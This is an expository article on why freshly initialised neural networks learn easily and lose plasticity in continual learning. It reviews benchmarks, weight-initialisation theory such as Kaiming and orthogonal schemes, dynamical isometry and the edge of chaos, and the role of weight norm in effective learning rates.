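# Why newly initialised neural networks learn easily, and whether initialisation can preserve that ability

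## Loss of plasticity and why new networks are the standard of comparison

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as a guess at what the photograph shows. Its computing elements, called units, are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every output of the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. The unit passes this total, its preactivation, through a fixed activation function to produce its output. If layer $l-1$ has outputs $h_{l-1}$, and layer $l$ has a table of weights $W_l$, biases $b_l$ and activation function $\phi$, then the preactivations of layer $l$ are $z_l = W_l h_{l-1} + b_l$ and its outputs are $h_l = \phi(z_l)$. The most common activation function in this field is ReLU, which leaves positive preactivations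 unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. A gradient step moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the step size, or learning rate, sets how far they move. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats such steps, each computed on one example or a small batch of examples. An epoch is one full pass through the training data.

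Most networks are trained once, on one body of data. In continual learning, a network is trained on a sequence of tasks, starting each task with the weights it had at the end of the last. After enough tasks, it often learns a new one more slowly, or less well, than a network with fresh random weights would. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, where plasticity means how well a network can learn a new task from its current weights within a fixed training budget. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy, 2023) lists capacity loss, intransigence and the primacy bias among the effect's many names.

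### Two formal definitions

The budget belongs in the definition because a network's architecture says little about what training can make of it. As Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, point out, a billion-parameter network may be able to represent a vast range of functions, yet gradient descent will find none of them if every unit has stopped responding. They therefore define plasticity by a trial. Take the current weights $\theta_t$, draw a probe task with loss $\ell$ from some family $\mathcal{L}$, run the optimiser $\mathcal{O}$ for a set number of steps, and record the final loss. Averaged over many probes, this gives

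$$\mathcal{P}(\theta_t) = b - \mathbb{E}_{\ell \sim \mathcal{L}}\left[\ell(\theta_t^*)\right], \qquad \theta_t^* = \mathcal{O}(\theta_t, \ell).$$

Here $b$ is the loss of a trivial solution, such as always guessing the average target, so a higher $\mathcal{P}$ means more plasticity. The change over training is $\mathcal{P}(\theta_t) - \mathcal{P}(\theta_0)$, where $\theta_0$ is the network's own initial weights. The baseline $b$ cancels, and a negative result means that training has reduced the network's plasticity.

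The probes must not favour any particular kind of task. Lyle and colleagues took a second network with random weights $\omega_0$, multiplied its output by 100,000, applied a sine and added an offset $a$, which gives the target $a + \sin(10^5 f(x;\omega_0))$. The multiplier is so large that the sine changes rapidly with the input, so similar inputs get unrelated targets. They set $a$ to the mean prediction of the network under test, because a new network's predictions lie near zero and targets centred on zero would have given it an advantage. In experiments on agents that learn from rewards, they paused training every 5,000 steps, trained a copy of the network on ten such targets for 2,000 steps each, and then resumed the original run.

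Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, count a fraction instead of a final loss. For a task $\tau$, let $L^\star_{\mathcal{F},\tau}$ be the lowest loss that any setting of the weights could reach. The removable loss at weights $\theta$ is $\Delta_\tau(\theta) = L_\tau(f_\theta) - L^\star_{\mathcal{F},\tau}$. If $\theta^\tau_t$ denotes the weights after a budget of $t$ steps on that task, then

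$$\mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{T},t}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[1 - \frac{\Delta_\tau(\theta^\tau_t)}{\Delta_\tau(\theta)}\right],$$

the expected share of removable loss that the budget eliminates. Subtracting the best achievable loss keeps plasticity apart from expressive power: a network too small for a task does not count as rigid merely because it is small.

The two definitions can rank networks differently. Suppose the lowest achievable loss on a task is 0.5, and one network starts at 2.0 and reaches 0.8 within the training budget. It has removed 1.2 of a possible 1.5, a score of 0.8. A second network starts at 4.0 and also reaches 0.8. It has removed 3.2 of a possible 3.5 and scores 0.91, although the two would tie under the 2023 definition. This can happen in practice because a network that has just been trained to fit one set of labels starts the next set with confident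 wrong answers and therefore a high loss. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) also measures a fraction of the starting loss, but it avoids this problem by building each probe target from the network's own current prediction plus a random offset between −1 and 1, so that every network starts from about the same loss.

### Why the comparison is with a fresh network

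A falling score alone does not prove a loss of plasticity, because later tasks may be harder. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, starting with five classes and adding five at a time. Any learner's accuracy would fall as classes were added, so at each stage they also trained a network from scratch on the same classes and compared the two accuracies. The incrementally trained network was ahead at first but fell behind after 40 classes. With all 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of the retrained network, about the same loss as from removing a major algorithmic advance such as batch normalisation (a standard rescaling of each layer's signals).

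Other researchers define their terms by the same comparison. In *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026) report a "gap to scratch", which is the accuracy of a network trained from scratch on a task minus the accuracy of the network that kept learning, with both trained under the same rule. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say that a network has lost plasticity if it cannot optimise its objective as effectively as a randomly initialised one. They add that the loss need not be permanent, since a network may pass through a region of weights where learning is slow and then leave it.

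A new network is also a high standard. Lyle and colleagues observe that researchers have spent several decades tuning random initialisation to make networks trainable. The weights left over from a previous task have not been tuned for that purpose.

### Forgetting and generalisation

Loss of plasticity reduces a network's ability to learn new tasks. It is easily confused with catastrophic forgetting, which *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes as the severe damage that training on new data can do to knowledge and skills a network already has. Either can happen without the other. A network whose weights are all replaced with new random ones forgets everything but fully regains its plasticity. Conversely, Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, cite PackNet, a method that protects old tasks by freezing the units they use.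 It eventually freezes every unit, so the network retains the old tasks but can no longer learn.

A network can lose plasticity in two ways. It may fail to fit the training data of a new task, or fit them only slowly, which is a failure of trainability. Or it may fit them perfectly but do worse than a new network on examples it has not seen, which is a failure of generalisation. Berariu and colleagues studied the failure of generalisation. They trained a network on half of CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, and then on the whole dataset. Its final test accuracy was lower than that of a network trained on the whole dataset from the start.

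Methods that protect trainability may not protect generalisation. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, first trained networks on small or partly mislabelled portions of several image collections, then on the full, clean data. The networks reached near-perfect training accuracy, much like new ones, but generalised worse. In the hardest case, where the first phase used a tenth of the data and half the labels were random, four methods meant to protect trainability helped the networks fit the training data faster, but none improved accuracy on unseen images. A result about trainability therefore cannot be assumed to hold for generalisation, or vice versa, and *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that the literature often mixes the two terms. Formal definitions of plasticity also differ in which of the two they measure.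 Lyle and colleagues measure how well a network fits arbitrary targets on inputs it already knows, which is trainability. Rosseau and colleagues use the expected loss over all data a task could produce, so their measure includes generalisation.

### The demonstration on Continual ImageNet

Until recently, the evidence for loss of plasticity came mostly from short task sequences or from reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), where many other things can go wrong. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, the preprint of their journal article, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid both weaknesses with a problem they call Continual ImageNet. They took 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs, with 700 images per class, and paired the classes at random. Each task was to tell the two classes in a pair apart, with 1,200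 training images and 200 test images, all shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Because the pairs are random, the tasks get no harder on average as the sequence goes on.

The network had three convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. The researchers set its weights randomly only once, before the first task. On each task, they trained it for 250 passes through the training images in batches of 100, a total of 3,000 gradient steps, and then measured its accuracy on the test images. They ran 2,000 tasks in a row and repeated the sequence 30 times for each setting.

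Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, so the share of wrong answers roughly doubled. (The journal version gives "up to 88%" for the early tasks.) A linear network, which has no hidden layers, also achieves about 77%. The largest of the three step sizes shown, 0.01, did best on the first two tasks but ended below the linear network. With the two smaller step sizes, accuracy rose at first, then declined, and finished only slightly above the linear network's. Dohare and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with many architectures and optimisers, and one of them reproduced the result independently to rule out a programming error.

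At the start of each new task, the researchers set the weights into the two output units to zero. This is common practice, but it gives the network a hint that the task has changed, and they called it less than ideal for studying plasticity. The reset should, if anything, help the network, so it is unlikely to explain the decline, but scores with and without it are not directly comparable. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), for example, uses the same 2,000-task problem without the reset. Accuracy on Continual ImageNet is also measured on unseen images, so the fall from 89% to 77% could reflect both poorer fitting and poorer generalisation.

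### Permuted digits and three things that change together

Dohare and colleagues then studied loss of plasticity more closely using Online Permuted MNIST, which needs less computation. MNIST is a collection of 60,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each task rearranges the pixels of every image in the same random way, and the next task uses a new rearrangement. The researchers ran 800 such tasks. The standard network had three hidden layers of 2,000 units each. The network received each image once per task, and its score was the share of images it classified correctly as they arrived.

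The shuffled tasks are all equally hard for a fresh network, because a fully connected network with independent random weights treats every pixel position alike before training. Any trend in the scores across the 800 tasks must therefore come from what training has done to the network. Accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily. It fell with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 units per layer, though most in the smaller networks, and it fell whether the shuffling changed after every 10,000 examples or after every million.

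Three other measurements changed alongside the decline. The number of dead units rose. A dead unit gives the same output, usually zero, for every input in the data; in a ReLU network this happens when its preactivation is negative for all of them. No gradient then reaches the unit's incoming weights, so they stop changing. Dohare and colleagues counted dead units on a sample of 2,000 images at the start of each task and found that up to 25% of units had died after 800 tasks at a step size of 0.01. The average size of the weights also grew throughout, and the effective rank of the hidden layers, a continuous measure of how many independent directions their outputs really use, fell.

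The steady change in these three measures as plasticity declines does not establish that they cause the decline, and the researchers report a case that the measures do not explain. Dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, left all three measures about where ordinary training left them, but the loss of plasticity was worse. In the journal version, Dohare and colleagues conclude that other causes must be possible.

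That version also extends the demonstration to reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk in an unchanging environment, using a standard algorithm. Its performance rose for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it failed in every episode. The robot's data change as its behaviour changes, so plasticity matters even when no experimenter switches the task.

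### The random-label benchmark

A third family of experiments measures trainability alone, without generalisation. The researcher randomly labels a fixed set of images, trains the network until it has memorised the labels, then draws new random labels and continues training from the current weights. The labels are unrelated to the images' content, so there is nothing to generalise. As with permuted pixels, every round is equally hard for a newly initialised network.

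The details vary between studies, so "random-label MNIST" in two papers may mean problems of quite different size. Kumar and colleagues use 1,200 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and train for 400 epochs on each of 50 tasks. With batches of 16, this makes 30,000 gradient steps per task. They score the average accuracy over all batches of a task, which rewards fast learning as well as a good final result. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) uses 51,200 MNIST images and 40,000 steps per task.

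On this benchmark, a network can end up doing no better than guessing. Nakatsuka and Kubo trained a small network that used ELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, on random-label CIFAR-10. Its accuracy over tasks 31 to 50 averaged 10.1%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten labels.

Such sequences are severe by design, and their severity depends partly on how suddenly the labels change. Lyle and colleagues gave networks the same total amount of relabelling but varied how much of it happened at once. Changing 1% of the labels at a time did little harm, while changing all of them at once did the most. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) blended each task into the next on four benchmarks and also found that gradual change greatly reduced the loss of plasticity. The benchmarks are therefore useful for studying why plasticity disappears,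 but a poor guide to how much of it a network would lose in ordinary use.

### The argument from the starting weights

Dohare and colleagues argue from their experiments that the initial weight distribution "must have some unique properties" that make learning easy in the beginning. The training rule, architecture and step size are the same on the last task as on the first, and the tasks are equally hard. Only the learner's weights have changed, from small random numbers to the values produced by fitting the previous task.

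A network trained on earlier tasks may differ from a new one in more than its weights, because some optimisers also store information about past gradients and carry it across tasks. This stored information could also explain the loss of plasticity. In the Continual ImageNet runs, it was a momentum term that keeps 90% of its value at each step, so less than 1% of the old content remains after 50 of a task's 3,000 steps. The premise that only the weights differ is therefore close enough to true for those runs. It is less safe for Adam, a popular optimiser with a longer memory.

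The word "unique" is too strong for these curves. On permuted digits, and on Continual ImageNet at the smaller step sizes, accuracy rose before it fell, and on CIFAR-100 the incrementally trained network was more accurate than the retrained one until it had 40 classes. A little training evidently preserves whatever property lets new networks learn easily, and may add something useful to it. The argument does establish that weights late in the sequence lack something that fresh weights have, or have picked up something harmful.

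A random draw fixes many features of a network at once, and it is unclear which of them make learning easy. Dohare and colleagues list diverse units, units that are not saturated (that is, not stuck at an extreme of their activation function), small weights, "etc." Researchers have pursued four candidates, some of them since before that article appeared. The scale of the weights may matter, since a gradient step of a given length changes the direction of a small set of weights more than that of a large one. The activity of the units may also matter, since nearly every unit in a well-initialised network responds to some inputs and not to others, each in its own way. Rosseau and colleagues focus on the singular values of the layers, the factors by which a layer stretches or shrinks signals along different directions. If some of these are close to zero, gradient descent can barely change the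 network's outputs in the corresponding directions. Lyle and colleagues emphasise the shape of the loss surface around the starting point, which may curve so sharply after long training that steps of the usual size no longer make steady progress.

These candidate causes are hard to test separately because changing one usually changes the others. For example, a dead unit lowers the rank of its layer, and larger weights can make the loss surface steeper in some directions than in others.

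## What standard initialisation schemes guarantee

An initialisation scheme is the rule for setting a network's weights before training. The weights have to be random, because two units that start with identical incoming and outgoing weights compute the same output, receive the same gradient and stay identical. Most schemes draw every weight independently from a distribution centred on zero and set the biases to zero, so only the spread of the distribution is left to choose. Even slight stretching or shrinking at each layer compounds in a deep network, so a poorly chosen spread can make signals or gradients vanish or explode before the first training step.

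### Keeping signals the same size

In the years before 2010, a common rule drew each weight uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the unit, called its fan-in. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, worked out what variance the weights need if signals are to keep their size from layer to layer. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.)

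Take one preactivation, $z = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i h_i$. Suppose the weights have mean zero and variance $v$, and are independent of one another and of the inputs $h_i$. Each product $w_i h_i$ then has mean zero and variance $v\,\mathbb{E}[h^2]$. The products are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = n\,v\,\mathbb{E}[h^2].$$

The size of a layer's outputs also depends on the activation function. Glorot and Bengio considered functions such as tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1 with a slope of about one near zero. Small preactivations pass through it nearly unchanged, so the layer's outputs have a mean square of about $\mathrm{Var}(z)$. Each layer therefore multiplies the signal's variance by $nv$, and the signal keeps its size only if $v = 1/n$.

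In the backward pass, the gradient at a unit's output is a weighted sum of the gradients at the $m$ units it feeds (its fan-out), so the same argument gives a factor of $mv$ per layer and the condition $v = 1/m$. The conditions $v = 1/n$ and $v = 1/m$ both hold only where neighbouring layers have the same width. Glorot and Bengio compromised on $v = 2/(n+m)$, which equals $1/n$ when the widths match. Programmers often call this Xavier initialisation, after Glorot's first name.

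The older uniform rule gives weights a variance of only $1/(3n)$, so it cuts the signal's variance to about a third at every layer. In networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 tanh units each, the new rule lowered test error from 27.15% to 15.60% on a synthetic task of recognising overlapping shapes, and from 55.9% to 52.92% on CIFAR-10.

ReLU breaks one step of this derivation, because it does not pass small preactivations through unchanged. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, corrected for it. If the weights are symmetric around zero, a preactivation is as likely to be negative as positive. ReLU replaces the negative half with zero, which removes half of the mean square, so $\mathbb{E}[h^2] = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(z)$. From one layer to the next,

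$$\mathrm{Var}(z_l) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,n_l\,v_l\,\mathrm{Var}(z_{l-1}),$$

and the variance stays constant when $v = 2/n$. This is Kaiming initialisation, again after a first name. On the way back, the slope of ReLU is one for half of the units and zero for the rest, so the same factor of a half appears and the condition becomes $v = 2/m$.

When a layer's input and output widths differ, the forward and backward versions conflict. *Beyond Folklore* (2019) proposes the geometric mean of fan-in $n$ and fan-out $m$ as a compromise, and criticises the many papers that cite Kaiming initialisation without specifying a version. Kaiming He and colleagues had argued that either version is enough. If every layer uses a weight variance of $2/m$, each layer multiplies the forward signal's variance by $n/m$, and the intermediate widths cancel across the network, leaving only the ratio of the first width to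 the last. A network whose layers widen from 64 units to 512 would therefore reduce the signal's variance by a factor of eight, regardless of its depth.

### What a small error does

Kaiming initialisation gives the weights of a ReLU unit with 512 inputs a variance of 2/512, or a standard deviation of 0.0625. Using 0.06875 instead, which is 10% too large, multiplies the signal's variance by $1.1^2 = 1.21$ at every layer. After 50 layers the variance is $1.21^{50}$, or nearly 14,000, times larger than intended, and a typical preactivation is about 117 times larger. If the standard deviation is 10% too small, the variance after 50 layers is about 1/38,000 of its intended value. Using a weight variance of $1/n$ instead of $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, halves the signal's variance at every layer.

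Kaiming He and colleagues saw the effect of that last mistake in image networks. A 22-layer ReLU network trained under both rules, but its error began to fall sooner under the Kaiming rule. A 30-layer network trained under the Kaiming rule but stalled completely under the Glorot rule. The researchers also explained why another team's networks had been hard to train when their initial weights had a fixed standard deviation of 0.01. In a version with ten convolutional layers, the gradient that reached the second layer was about 1/17,000 of the size it should have been.

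A good initialisation scheme allows training to start, but does not necessarily improve the final result. On a 14-layer network that both schemes could train, He and colleagues measured error rates of 33.82% with their scheme and 33.90% with Glorot's, and found neither clearly better. A 30-layer network that only their scheme could train ended with an error rate of 38.56%, worse than the 14-layer network.

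The right variance also depends on the architecture and on whether noise is added to the signal. In a residual network, each block adds its input to its output, so the signal grows even if the block's weights preserve its size. *Deep Residual Networks and Weight Initialization* (2017) shows that the variance must therefore be $c/(nL)$ for some constant $c$, shrinking with the number of layers $L$ as well as with $n$. The signal then grows by a factor of about $1 + c/L$ per block, so its total growth over $L$ blocks stays bounded, which it would not if each block increased the signal by a fixed percentage. According to *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018), adding random noise at each layer makes the signal explode in a ReLU network with Kaiming weights, while in a tanh network the signal's variance always settles.

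Even for a plain network, the formulas describe an average over many random draws. In any one network of width $N$, the logarithm of the signal's length changes randomly from layer to layer. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) describes the known correction, which keeps the typical length constant by raising the weight variance above its infinite-width value by an amount of order $1/N$.

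### From the average direction to every direction

Initialisation rules that preserve variance control only the average amount by which a network stretches its inputs. The Jacobian of a network is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, and its singular values give the stretch in each direction. Preserving variance sets the average squared singular value to one. Suppose a Jacobian has 100 singular values, of which one is 10 and the other 99 are zero. The average square is one, so a random vector keeps its squared length on average. But changing the input in any of 99 directions has no effect on the output, and error signals are also lost in 99 directions during backpropagation.

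Deep products of random matrices come close to this caricature. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) found this in linear networks, which have no activation function, so the Jacobian is just the product of the weight matrices. With Gaussian (bell-curve) weights of variance $1/n$, where $n$ is the layer width, most singular values of the product become vanishingly small as depth grows, while a few become very large. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) gives the largest squared singular value for $L$ layers as $(L+1)^{L+1}/L^L$. That is 4 for one layer and about 137 for fifty, although the average squared singular value stays at one.

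As a remedy, Saxe and colleagues proposed orthogonal initialisation, which draws each weight matrix at random from those that satisfy $W^\top W = I$. Such matrices rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so its singular values all equal one however many layers are added. They used the term dynamical isometry for the general condition that as many singular values of the Jacobian as possible lie close to the same constant. They then trained linear networks of up to 100 layers on MNIST. With orthogonal weights, the number of training steps barely depended on depth. With independent weights scaled to preserve gradient size on average, the number kept rising as layers were added. The difference was modest at around six layers, a typical depth at the time.

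With activation functions, the Jacobian also contains their slopes. Pennington and colleagues calculated the full range of its singular values for several cases. On any given input, about half the units in a new ReLU network have slope zero, so each layer blocks changes in about half of its directions. Orthogonal weights cannot fix this, and they concluded that ReLU networks cannot achieve dynamical isometry. Tanh-like networks can achieve it with orthogonal weights, though not with Gaussian ones, if their preactivations are small enough to stay on the nearly straight part of the curve. For a simplified tanh made of three straight pieces, a network of $L$ layers needs a fraction of about $1 - 1/L$ of its units on the sloping piece. At 200 layers that is 99.5%, so the network starts out almost linear.

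Pennington and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10 with networks of 200 layers and 400 units per layer. All had an average squared singular value of one, and each had its own tuned learning rate. The most isometric tanh network learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU network. These networks differed in both activation function and singular values, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. A cleaner test compared orthogonal with Gaussian weights in the same tanh network. Orthogonal weights helped greatly at a small weight variance, where the theory predicted near-isometry, but made little difference at a larger one. The pattern held with all four optimisers they tried.

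*Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (Xiao, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to convolutional networks. The researchers trained a 4,000-layer tanh network on MNIST, starting from either Gaussian or orthogonal weights of the same variance. The Gaussian version was still below 60% accuracy after 90,000 steps, while the orthogonal one passed 60% within one epoch and reached 95% after 10,000 steps.

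Orthogonal weights alone did not make such networks generalise. A convolutional layer applies a small grid of weights to each patch of the image. If the weights have the same variance across the grid, every layer blurs the signal slightly, and after thousands of layers little spatial detail remains. Xiao and colleagues found that most of their very deep networks fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly but did worse on new images as depth increased, with about 70% accuracy at 2,048 layers. Their solution, Delta-Orthogonal initialisation, puts an orthogonal matrix at the centre of the grid and zeros everywhere else. With it they trained a network of 10,000 layers, without residual connections or batch normalisation, to 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. However, test accuracy stopped improving with depth after tens or hundreds of layers.

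### Choosing the distribution of preactivations

Learning also requires that a network keep different inputs apart. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, followed pairs of inputs through wide random networks with weight variance $\sigma_w^2/n$ and bias variance $\sigma_b^2$. In such a network the preactivations of a layer have a nearly Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Their variance $q_l$ follows from that of the layer before, where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable:

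$$q_l = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi\left(\sqrt{q_{l-1}}\,Z\right)^2\right] + \sigma_b^2.$$

In tanh networks, $q_l$ often settles at a fixed value $q^*$ within about four layers. The correlation between the preactivations for two inputs changes more slowly, typically over about 20 layers, and where it ends up depends on

$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi'\left(\sqrt{q^*}\,Z\right)^2\right].$$

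$\chi_1$ is the factor by which one layer multiplies a small squared difference between inputs, and it equals the layer's average squared singular value. If $\chi_1$ is below one, the network is in the ordered phase, and all inputs converge to the same point. If it is above one, the network is chaotic, and even very similar inputs drift apart. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) showed that gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. The boundary, $\chi_1 = 1$, is called the edge of chaos. For ReLU, the squared slope averages one half, so $\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2/2$ and the boundary lies at $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, which is the Kaiming rule. For tanh, the boundary is a curve of weight and bias variances.

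Schoenholz and colleagues argued that a random network can be trained only if information about the input reaches the last layer, which limits its depth. In the ordered phase, differences between inputs decay over a depth scale of $-1/\ln \chi_1$ layers, or about 9.5 layers when $\chi_1 = 0.9$. Xiao and colleagues tested the prediction on convolutional networks of 10 to 600 layers. The maximum depth they could train on MNIST was close to six times the depth scale, which would be about 57 layers in this example. At the edge of chaos, the depth scale becomes infinite.

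Inputs can still become too similar in a ReLU network with Kaiming weights. Poole and colleagues' equations give two unrelated inputs a correlation of 0.32 after one layer and about 0.87 after ten. *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks* (2019) describes the same problem in terms of variance. A unit's preactivation varies both across inputs and across random draws of the weights. Kaiming initialisation keeps the sum of these two variances constant across layers, but in a deep ReLU network almost all of it comes from the weights, so any one network gives nearly the same response to every input. Batch normalisation prevents this by forcing each preactivation to vary across inputs by a fixed amount.

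*Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (Martens, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) describes two extremes that an initialisation has to avoid. If the outputs hardly depend on how far apart the inputs are, training is slow or the network generalises badly. If the network is too close to linear, its weights must change a lot before it can compute anything nonlinear. The preactivations determine where a network falls between these extremes, because they determine which part of the activation function its units use.

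Preactivations with mean 0 and variance 1 work well enough for many common activation functions at moderate depth, as Lyle and colleagues note in their 2024 paper, but no single mean and variance can suit every function. Suppose some function $\phi_0$ works best with mean 0 and variance 1. Define a second function $\phi_1(x) = \phi_0(\sqrt{10}\,(x-3))$, which is $\phi_0$ squeezed and shifted to the right. For $\phi_1$ to behave as $\phi_0$ did, its preactivations need mean 3 and variance 0.1.

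Martens and colleagues kept the distribution fixed and instead rescaled and shifted the activation function to suit it. This worked even for functions that usually perform very badly in deep networks. On ImageNet, residual networks prepared this way trained without normalisation layers about as fast as standard ones, but generalised slightly worse. Networks without residual connections matched that speed only with a stronger optimiser that uses estimates of curvature.

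*Optimized Weight Initialization on the Stiefel Manifold for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) constructs orthogonal-type weights that push activity further into the positive range with each layer, so that fewer units die. A potential drawback is that a ReLU unit with only positive preactivations is linearised.

### Where the theory stops

All these results describe weights before training. The formula $\mathrm{Var}(z) = n\,v\,\mathbb{E}[h^2]$ assumes that weights and inputs are independent, and the first gradient step ends that independence because the step depends on the inputs. Glorot and Bengio acknowledged that their variance calculations no longer apply once training is under way. They also found that in tanh networks, the gradients for the weights began at roughly the same size in every layer but became unequal during training, especially under the older rule.

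The factor of one half for ReLU is just as fragile, since it requires preactivations that are symmetric around zero. A dead unit outputs zero for every input, so its factor is zero. If training makes all of a layer's preactivations positive for every input, the factor is one, and a following layer with Kaiming weights would double the mean square of the signal instead of preserving it.

Dynamical isometry also fades. Pennington and colleagues tracked the singular values of tanh networks during training on a single task and found that isometry lasted for some time. Networks that started with a small but clearly nonzero preactivation variance kept it longer than those that started closest to perfect isometry. They also learned fastest and reached the best test accuracy.

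On one fixed dataset, this loss may do little harm, because the scheme has served its purpose once the network is learning well. In continual learning, however, each new task starts from the trained weights. Chung, Cherif and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning* that training may move the weights into a region from which they can no longer adapt easily, and they use a penalty to keep the weight matrices near orthogonal throughout. The derivation of Kaiming initialisation doesn't depend on the task, so newly drawn weights would suit the thousandth task as well as the first. But the derivation gives no reason to expect that weights trained on 999 tasks still resemble a new draw.

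## The view that small weights keep a network plastic

Initialisation schemes give a network small weights, but ordinary gradient descent doesn't keep them small, and they usually grow during training. On permuted digits, Dohare and colleagues saw the average size of the weights grow as accuracy fell. Three of the methods they tried kept the weights small and also reduced the loss of plasticity. With Adam, dropout or a form of normalisation, the weights grew and the network ended up less accurate than with ordinary training.

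Such results suggest that fresh networks learn well because their weights are small, and that networks lose plasticity because their weights grow. This explanation covers every activation function, including those whose units cannot die. The size of the weights is also easy to measure and control through their norm, $\|\theta\|$, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. A large norm could slow learning in several ways.

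### Curvature, imbalance and saturation

Larger weights can make the loss surface curve more sharply, because backpropagation multiplies each layer's gradient by the weights of the layers above it. In a network with one weight per layer, output $w_2 w_1 x$ and loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_2 w_1 x - y)^2$, the curvature of the loss in the direction of $w_1$ is $(w_2 x)^2$, so doubling $w_2$ quadruples it. Gradient descent along that direction is stable only while the learning rate is below two divided by the curvature, so the largest stable rate falls to a quarter of its previous value, and a rate that suited the new network may overshoot. In real networks, Lyle and colleagues found in their 2024 study of the causes of plasticity loss that sharpness tends to rise with the weight norm. Rosseau and colleagues point to evidence that gradient descent itself limits this sharpening but doesn't eliminate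 it.

Layers may also grow at different rates. Suppose $w_2$ grows tenfold while $w_1$ stays the same. The curvature along $w_1$ rises a hundredfold, so the learning rate must fall about a hundredfold to keep $w_1$ stable, and $w_2$ then learns a hundred times more slowly. Lyle and colleagues found that uneven growth is not uncommon and that it makes learning harder, because updates to different layers no longer affect the output to a comparable degree.

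Large weights can also saturate the attention layers in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. These layers score how relevant each position in a text is to each other position, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares of attention. Each score is a product involving two weight matrices, so doubling both matrices quadruples the scores. If two positions have scores that differ by 1, softmax gives them 73% and 27% of the attention. Quadrupling the scores increases the difference to 4 and changes the shares to 98% and 2%. A small change in the scores then moves the shares only about an eleventh as far.

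### The effective learning rate

The best-understood mechanism applies to networks with normalisation layers. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's preactivations, separately for each input, to mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying the layer's weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies all its preactivations by $c$, and the normalisation then removes the factor. (This assumes that the layer has no separate biases.) The output therefore ignores the scale of the weights: $f(c\theta) = f(\theta)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$ gives

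$$\nabla f(c\theta) = \frac{1}{c}\nabla f(\theta),$$

so the gradient shrinks as the weights grow.

Suppose the weights have norm 10, the gradient has length 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. Plain gradient descent takes a step of length 0.1, or 1% of the norm. If the norm doubles to 20, the gradient halves and the step shrinks to 0.05, or 0.25% of the norm. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so its step stays at about 0.1 and the relative step only halves, to about 0.5%. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the effective learning rate as $\eta/\|\theta\|^2$ for plain gradient descent and $\eta/\|\theta\|$ for updates that do not depend on the gradient's length, where $\eta$ is the nominal learning rate.

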